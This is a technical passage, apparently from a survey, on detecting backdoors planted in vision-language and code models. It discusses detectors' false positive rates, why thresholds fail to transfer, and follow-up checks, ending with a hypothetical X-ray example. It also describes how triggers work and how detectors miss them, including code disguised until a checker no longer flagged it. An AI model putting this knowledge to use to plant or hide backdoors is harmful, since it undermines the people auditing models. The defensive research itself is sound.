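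TCAP handled that dataset well, with an F1 score of 98.85, but it did worse when Huang and colleagues ran it as a baseline. On InternVL2.5 with ScienceQA and a blended trigger, Liu and colleagues had reported a 0.15% attack success rate after cleaning, while Huang and colleagues measured 41.1%. Clean accuracy also fell from 87.7% to 67.0%, possibly because TCAP removed many clean examples. Developers of a competing method have less reason to tune a baseline carefully. Even so, two teams got very different results from the same method on nominally the same task, so a defender should not assume that its internal settings will transfer.

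### Removing a fixed share

A fixed-share rule has a predictable false positive rate, but it works well only when the defender guesses the poisoning rate correctly. If a defender removes the most suspicious 20% of 10,000 training examples and none are poisoned, the filter discards 2,000 clean examples. If 1,000 are poisoned and the score ranks them perfectly, the filter still discards 1,000 of the 9,000 clean examples, or 11.1%. If 3,000 are poisoned, the filter keeps at least 1,000 poisoned examples.

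For training data, those false positives may be tolerable. As a baseline, Liu and colleagues discarded 20% of the examples at random. Clean performance changed only slightly, by between −3.1 and +3.7 points across three models and five datasets. The attack still worked, because random removal leaves the poisoning rate unchanged. A ranked filter could do more harm than random removal if its false positives all came from one type of question, because the model would have few examples of that type left to learn from.

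The same rule would be unacceptable for screening live requests. A discarded training example may go unnoticed, but a service that rejected the most suspicious 20% of requests would turn away one legitimate request in five if its model were clean.

### Why thresholds fail to transfer

A score's scale depends on the model and on the inputs. UNMASK used the same formula and the same 5% target for 40 backdoored models, and the thresholds ranged from 0.018 to 1.348, a factor of about 75. The models differed in architecture, backdoor and sometimes prompts, so the range can't be attributed to any one of these.

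A threshold from one end of this range would fail at the other. One model's backdoor inserts chosen content into the answer, and its trigger word had a median score of 0.081. With a threshold of 1.348, UNMASK would miss about half or more of the triggered inputs on this model. A defender who used 0.018 on the model that needed 1.348 would flag at least the roughly 5% of clean prompts that scored above 1.348, and probably many more.

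A threshold can also fail to transfer between training recipes. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* sets the threshold for its weight-based detector at the highest score among clean models not used to define normal behaviour. Two of six clean models scored above it. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and rescaling their weight changes removed both false alarms.

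The alarms probably occur because the detector compares a suspect model's weight changes with those of a clean reference model. Fine-tuning tends to change all versions of a base model in similar ways, so most of the shared change cancels out when the two models are trained with the same recipe. A suspect trained at a quarter of the learning rate has changed less, so the cancellation is incomplete and the remaining difference looks unusual. The cancellation was also incomplete for a backdoored model trained at twice the usual rate, which had changed more than the reference. It scored 23 times the threshold, or 11 times after rescaling.

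Six clean models are too few to establish a low FPR, even with no alarms after rescaling, since the true rate could still be almost 40%. The threshold is also uncertain. If a defender sets it at the highest of n clean scores, a new clean model with the same recipe has a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding it. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the threshold came from a single held-out clean model, so that chance is 50%. The paper reports no false positives on Qwen, but one calibration model gives little reason to expect the same result on new clean models.

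This detector is only an analogy for detectors that change the text. For ToT, the corresponding training setting would be any that sharpens the model's probabilities, since this can lower a clean input's confidence gap below τ.

A defender can recalibrate on each customer's model, but this may replace false alarms with missed triggers. Suppose that the confidence gaps of clean inputs to an over-confident model are spread evenly between 0 and 0.08, and those of triggered inputs between 0 and 0.05. With τ at 0.1, ToT's confidence check flags every input. Lowering τ to 0.004 brings the FPR down to 5%, but the check then catches only 8% of triggered inputs, so an alarm raises the odds of a trigger by a factor of only 1.6. These numbers are invented, and real gaps might overlap less.

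Recalibration also has to match the mix of requests, which can change after deployment. Suppose a detector flags 1% of clean questions about images and 60% of clean captioning requests, because the captioning prompt never varies. If captioning requests make up 2% of the calibration set, the overall FPR is about 2.2%, which may seem acceptable. If they later grow to 30% of the traffic, the FPR rises to 18.7%, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed. A quantile computed over the whole calibration set would not show this risk.

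### When attacks are rare

Even a threshold that transfers perfectly may produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives 100,000 queries, of which 10 contain a trigger, and its detector has a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1%. The detector flags about 10 triggered queries and 1,000 clean ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are correct. At five minutes per alarm, a person would need more than 80 hours to review them all.

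An operator could not even tell from the number of alarms whether the model has a backdoor. On a clean model with the same FPR, the detector would raise about 1,000 alarms instead of 1,010. Chance alone makes the total vary by about 30 between batches of 100,000 queries, and uncertainty about the FPR adds far more. The detector is much more useful during a large attack. If 1,000 of the 100,000 queries contained the trigger, half of the alarms would be correct.

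The following table shows how stricter thresholds affect the detector with 10 triggered queries, assuming that clean and triggered scores are normally distributed with the same spread.

| FPR | False alarms | Triggers caught | Triggers missed | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 8.2 | 1.8 | 45% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 87% |

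The defender can eliminate 99% of the false alarms here and still catch about eight of the ten triggers, but setting the threshold requires many clean examples. An FPR of 0.01% takes at least 9,999, even if the defender sets the threshold at the highest clean score. With 50 examples, the lowest expected FPR is 2%, which means about 2,000 false alarms.

Real clean scores can also include many more extreme values than a normal distribution would, as in STRIP's tests on consumer complaints. Based on the LSTM's TPR at an FPR of 3%, its TPR at an FPR of 0.5% would be 87% if the scores were normally distributed, but the measured TPR was 63.1%. In the 100,000 queries, lowering the FPR from 3% to 0.5% would cut false alarms from about 3,000 to 500, but the detector would miss nearly four of the ten triggers instead of almost none.

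## Checks that separate a backdoor from ordinary insensitivity

An alarm from a text-perturbing detector suggests a backdoor but doesn't prove one. A trigger would explain why the output barely changed, but so would over-confidence, a redundant prompt or a stock answer. Repeating the test with another random prompt can't distinguish these causes, because any of them would produce another alarm. A follow-up test is useful if different causes would produce different results.

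Researchers have built several such checks, mostly for other purposes. No published work appears to evaluate any of them as a follow-up to a text-insensitivity alarm, so the error rates below come from related uses.

### Comparing the image with others in the same model

The easiest check is to run the same detector on many ordinary images, each with the same prompt as the flagged one. The detector will flag most of them if the model is over-confident in general or ignores a prompt that never changes, but only a few if a rare trigger caused the original alarm.

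The share of ordinary images that raise an alarm estimates the false positive rate for this model and prompt. The true positive rate cannot exceed 1, so by Bayes' rule an alarm multiplies the odds that an image contains a trigger by at most 1 ÷ the false positive rate. If 150 of 200 ordinary images raise an alarm, that factor is at most about 1.3. If 2 of 200 do, it could be as high as 100.

A high share means that the alarm is no longer evidence of a backdoor, but an over-confident model can still have one. A low share rules out general over-confidence but not an unusual, harmless cause, such as a scanner whose images the model fails to distinguish. The defender can check for that by comparing the flagged image with others from the same scanner. The other images should come from a trusted source, because live traffic may contain the trigger.

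CleanSight, the detector Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, makes a comparison of this kind. For each attention head in a few middle layers, it divides the attention that goes to the image by the attention that goes to the prompt. It then measures how many standard deviations each ratio is from its average on clean inputs to the same model, and combines these differences into one distance. It treats an input as suspicious if its distance is above a high percentile of the clean distances, such as the 99th. If a model attends heavily to every image, the clean averages are also high, so the ratios for a typical image are still close to them.

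On a backdoored LLaVA, the ratios separated triggered inputs from clean ones almost perfectly in most layers. However, Zhang and colleagues put the trigger in half of their 3,000 fine-tuning examples, far more than the 1% to 10% common in other experiments, and the separation may be less clear with a weaker backdoor. A threshold at the 99th percentile flags about 1% of clean inputs by construction, even when the model has no backdoor.

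### Changing the image and keeping the text

A patch trigger controls the answer from one small part of the image. A defender can look for such a region by keeping the question fixed and covering parts of the image in turn. But a clean model's answer can also depend on one region. For example, if the question is "What is written on the sign?", the sign should control the answer. A trigger can be recognized because it also works in other images, where it has nothing to do with the right answer.

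Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, turned this property into a detector for image classifiers:

1. Use Grad-CAM, a method that produces a heat map of the areas that most support the predicted class, to find a suspect region.
2. Subtract areas that also support other likely classes, which helps to separate a patch from the object behind it.
3. Paste the region onto many clean images and count how many get the suspect image's class.
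4. Paste noise of the same shape onto the same images and record the model's average confidence.
5. Flag the input if the two results are unusual compared with those for regions from clean images.

The noise is a control, because a large region can change the prediction on almost any image just by hiding what was there. If noise in the same place disrupts the model as much, the region's content did not cause the change.

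The table shows how a version for multimodal models might turn out. The numbers are invented, for a region pasted into 100 ordinary images.

| Source of the region | Images that get the suspicious answer | Images whose answer changes when noise covers the same place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch trigger | 96 | 4 |
| Small ordinary object | 6 | 4 |
| Large part of a picture | 70 | 75 |
| Mark that a clean model uses as a shortcut | 85 | 4 |

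The test separates a trigger from an ordinary object and from a region that merely hides the picture, but not from an accidental shortcut. It also doesn't show that someone tampered with the model, because *SentiNet* is meant to catch adversarial patches too, which an attacker designs to fool a model that has no backdoor. In Chou and colleagues' tests, its TPR averaged 96.22% and its FPR 4.64% across backdoors, trojaned networks and adversarial patches. These rates are for classifiers with a fixed set of labels, and there appears to be no published evaluation of the pasting test on MLLM inputs that a text-based detector has flagged. In that setting, the defender could also ask a different question about each image, since a fixed-answer trigger should work whatever the question is.

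Zhang and colleagues found that a defence that transforms the image barely reduced attack success on a backdoored LLaVA, although it worked on a backdoored CLIP. An answer that survives a flip or a slight resize may therefore still depend on a patch, and the defender has to cover or remove that region. When Zhang and colleagues spread the model's attention evenly over the image, the backdoor stopped working, even though every pixel of the trigger was still there. Suppressing only the image tokens with unusually high attention also removed the attacker's answer and preserved the ordinary content. This is good evidence that attention to those tokens was a cause of the attack in their models, not just a side effect.

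Masking a region of an image can also remove something the task needs. *TrustVLA* (2026), a defence for robot policies, masks image tokens and looks for a small set whose removal makes its score fall sharply. The paper also tests an idealised version that knows exactly where the trigger is, and warns that even this version can fail because filling in that location may disturb surroundings the robot relies on. A changed answer after masking is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor unless masks of the same size elsewhere leave the answer unchanged.

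Backdoors that add text to a normal answer need a different comparison. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes heat maps for TrojVLM, an attack of this kind. With the trigger in the upper left corner, the heat map highlighted both the corner and the parts of the picture relevant to the question. Covering the corner should remove the added phrase and leave the rest of the answer, so the defender has to check for the phrase rather than for a change in the whole answer. On clean images, the backdoored model's heat maps were much like a clean model's, so they would probably not reveal the attack.

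Failing to find a controlling region does not rule out a trigger. A search that hides one small square of the image at a time could miss the blended pattern in the *BackdoorVLM* benchmark, or the benchmark's ImgTrojan attack, which uses an entire image as the trigger, because most of the trigger remains visible at every step.

### Clean models trained in the same way

An accidental shortcut and a planted one can look identical inside a single model, but they differ in origin. A defender can therefore test whether clean training on the same task also produces the effect, by fine-tuning several control models from the same base model, with the same settings, on data known to be clean. If most of the controls are also insensitive to the text on the flagged image, the task or the training recipe is enough to explain the alarm. If none of them are, the cause is something particular to the suspect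 model or its data.

Suitable training data for the controls is hard to get. If a fine-tuning service trains them on the customer's upload, they would learn any backdoor it contains, so a backdoored model would match them and wrongly appear clean. Data from elsewhere avoids this problem but may lack a harmless quirk of the customer's data. An ordinary shortcut that the customer's model learned from that quirk would then look like a backdoor.

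The number of controls limits how strong the evidence can be. With four controls, a clean suspect has a 20% chance of getting the most extreme score by luck. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 controls, which requires a lot of compute for a large model.

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EntropyScan*, carried out the largest comparison of this type for vision-language models. They trained 96 backdoored models and 96 clean ones, and gave each clean model the same training settings as its backdoored counterpart. EntropyScan is a model-level detector that measures how the first layer of the language model spreads its attention over the image. It compares the suspect with the developer's official model on 200 clean images. For attention shares p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to 1, the entropy it uses is

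H = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

This is 0 if all the attention goes to one image token and close to 1 if it is spread evenly over many. The detector raises an alarm if the AUROC for separating the two models' scores is at least 0.8.

Any fine-tuning moves a model away from the official version, so without matched controls, EntropyScan might only have been detecting fine-tuning. It had a recall of 0.973 and raised no false alarms on the 96 clean models. If those models were independent, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%, but many of them shared training data and settings, so the uncertainty is larger. The paper's F1 scores are less useful. In one setting, it reports an F1 of 0.5 for a baseline that found none of the backdoored models, when the correct value is zero.

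Ge and colleagues conclude that the detector is not just picking up traces of ordinary fine-tuning. That is reasonable for their training recipe, but they trained every model for two epochs with the same batch size, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a clean model trained for much longer. It also measures attention rather than text insensitivity, and the corresponding experiment for Trap on Text has apparently not been published. A simple design would be to fine-tune matched pairs of models, run the detector on each model with the same clean inputs, and compare the alarm rates.

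### Whether the effect survives clean fine-tuning

A customer who cannot train control models may be able to buy a second model instead. In *Lie Detector*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) consider a user who hires two independent providers to train a model for the same task. Their method searches for a small image pattern that produces a target output and makes the two models' internal features as different as possible. If it finds one, at least one of the models is suspect.

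Such a pattern need not be a backdoor, because an optimiser can often find a patch that fools a clean model. The method therefore fine-tunes each model on 10% of the clean dataset and measures how often the pattern works before and after. It reports a backdoor if

success rate before − success rate after > 20 percentage points

The check treats a fall from 95% to 60% as a sign of a backdoor, but not a fall from 95% to 80%, because clean data should weaken an association learned from poisoned examples but leave a general weakness to adversarial patterns in place.

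The false positive rate on clean models was between 0% and 10%. For ResNet-18 image classifiers, it was 0% in five of six settings and 5% in the other. For LLaVA, it was 0%, 5%, 5% and 10% in four settings, and the detection rates were 90% to 95%. Each LLaVA setting had 10 clean models, so a single run can only give multiples of 10%. The 5% figures are presumably averages over several runs.

In an ablation, the FPR was between 10% and 30% on six types of model without the fine-tuning step. Adding the step reduced it to 0% on all six and did not change the detection rate. This is encouraging, but if each result comes from 10 clean models, a true FPR of 25% would still produce no false alarms about 6% of the time.

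An ordinary shortcut could meet the same criterion. Suppose a clean model has learned to associate a clinic's logo with healthy patients. If the logo appears equally often with healthy and sick patients in the new fine-tuning data, training would tend to weaken that association. The logo's success rate might fall from 80% to 30%, and the rule would report a backdoor. If the new data contain the same correlation as the old, the shortcut may survive and the model would pass. The result for a clean model therefore depends on which examples the defender uses. The main experiments in *Lie Detector* do not include clean models with a known shortcut, so the size of this problem is unknown.

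The rule can also miss real backdoors. If a trigger works 15% of the time, its success rate cannot fall by more than 15 points, and a trigger that resists fine-tuning may not weaken enough to be caught. For models that write text, the published formula also uses the attacker's target output, which a defender would not normally know. An earlier alarm could help, because an answer that stayed the same when the question changed is a candidate for the target, and a region that passes the pasting test is a candidate for the trigger. The defender could then measure how often the two appear together before and after clean fine-tuning, without searching for either. This combination also has no published evaluation.

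### Checking the content of repeated outputs

The remaining approach accepts that some harmless outputs will be repetitive and asks whether the repeated output is dangerous. CodeScan, the code scanner that Yan and colleagues presented in March 2026, was their answer to BAIT's false alarms on lists of months and similar code. The defender chooses a type of security weakness and supplies 20 clean prompts from code where it could occur. For each token in a vocabulary, CodeScan then works as follows:

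1. Append the token to all 20 prompts and collect the model's continuations.
2. Convert each line of code to its grammatical structure, replacing names, constants and arguments with placeholders.
3. Group the continuations by structure, line by line, and keep those that mostly agree.
4. Ask a language model, GPT-5 mini, whether the shared code contains the chosen weakness. If it does, flag the model.

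The placeholders let CodeScan match insecure code that BAIT missed because the names varied. A group of continuations with the same structure counts as dominant if it has more than five members and at least twice as many as the next largest group. With groups of 12, 5 and 3, CodeScan follows the group of 12 to the next line. With groups of 7, 6, 4 and 3, no group is dominant. The entropy of the group sizes is 1.93 bits, above the cutoff of 85% of the 2-bit maximum, so CodeScan stops and keeps only the lines on which the continuations had agreed.

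The table compares results on models with about 7 billion parameters. "Content check alone" means the language model looked for a shared weakness in all 20 continuations, without the grouping step.

| Method | Poisoned models flagged, with the right weakness | Clean models flagged | FPR | Average time per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 8 of 84 | 19 of 27 | 70.37% | 4.5 hours |
| Content check alone | 77 of 84 | 3 of 27 | 11.11% | 2.9 hours |
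| CodeScan | 81 of 84 | 2 of 27 | 7.41% | 1 hour |

CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models, but in three cases the code it recovered did not match the attack. Its advantage over BAIT is far too large to be due to chance. Its false-positive rate is less certain, because flagging 2 of 27 clean models is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 24%. Most of the improvement seems to come from the content check, which did nearly as well alone. The grouping step mainly saves time by giving the language model far less code to read. The comparison somewhat favors the content check, since it could also use the first token of the real target if it had not found the attack by the time limit.

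The low FPR is less impressive because Yan and colleagues told the language model to ignore an insecure line of code that clean models often wrote. The line is common in networking code and accepts connections from any network, which is one of the weaknesses in the test. They excluded it because it was not the code they had planted. That is sensible in an experiment, but a defender who doesn't know the attacker's code could not be sure which insecure code to ignore.

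A content check can find only what the defender has specified and the language model recognises as harmful. In one experiment, the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite an insecure web-page function until GPT-5 no longer detected the problem. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, identified what the disguised code did but still reported no vulnerability. The researchers then planted this code in a model. CodeScan's grouping step recovered it when given the right first token, but a person had to confirm the result because GPT-5 mini could not.

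Outside code, the attacker's target may not need a disguise, because models normally write sentences like "I can't answer this question" and "No abnormality is seen". The harm is that the attacker can make such a sentence appear where it is wrong, which nobody can judge from the sentence alone. A content check would pass the fixed refusals in the Trap on Text experiments along with the harmless captions. In these cases it is better to check whether the answer is right for the image, but that requires a doctor or another reliable source.

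### A clean X-ray model with one prompt

To see how the checks work together, suppose a hospital fine-tunes a multimodal model on 5,000 chest X-rays and their reports. None of the data are poisoned, and the prompt is always "Describe the findings". Trap on Text flags an X-ray because the model writes "The lungs are clear. No abnormality is seen" for both the real prompt and a random one, with almost the same confidence.

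The defender first runs the detector on 200 other X-rays from a trusted archive, and 184 raise an alarm. The false positive rate is therefore about 92%, which makes the original alarm almost useless as evidence. It multiplies the odds of a trigger by at most 1.09.

Next, the defender divides the flagged X-ray into 16 squares and covers them one at a time. The report never changes, as expected for healthy lungs, because the absence of disease has no single location. For a more informative test, the defender pastes each square into the same place on 50 X-rays that show pneumonia and that the model reports correctly. No square changes more than three of the reports to "clear", and noise pasted in the same places changes about as many. This is good evidence against a small patch trigger but not against a pattern spread over the whole image.

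Finally, the defender fine-tunes five control models on the trusted archive with the same recipe, again using only one prompt. The detector flags 88% to 95% of the 200 X-rays on these models, so a constant prompt is enough to explain the alarms. The content check doesn't help, because "The lungs are clear" would look harmless even if an attacker had chosen it, and the fine-tuning test has no candidate pattern to measure.

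Now suppose that one result is different, and the square with the label "SCREENING" in the corner turns 40 of the 50 pneumonia reports into "clear", while noise in that corner changes only one. The label controls the answer, as a trigger would. But most people who come for screening are healthy, so a clean model could have learned this from unpoisoned data. Fine-tuning on X-rays in which the label is equally common among sick patients might reduce its effect from 80% to 30%. By the 20-point rule, the hospital would then wrongly conclude that someone had planted a backdoor.

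Control models could show whether the suspect model was tampered with if the defender trained them on the hospital's own archived reports from the same period, with their labels intact. If the label has the same effect in those models, the hospital's data are the likely cause. Controls trained on another hospital's X-rays would not have learned the shortcut, so they would make the suspect model look tampered with even if it wasn't. Whether or not anyone intended the label's effect, the hospital should stop using the model until the problem is fixed, because the label can make the model miss pneumonia.
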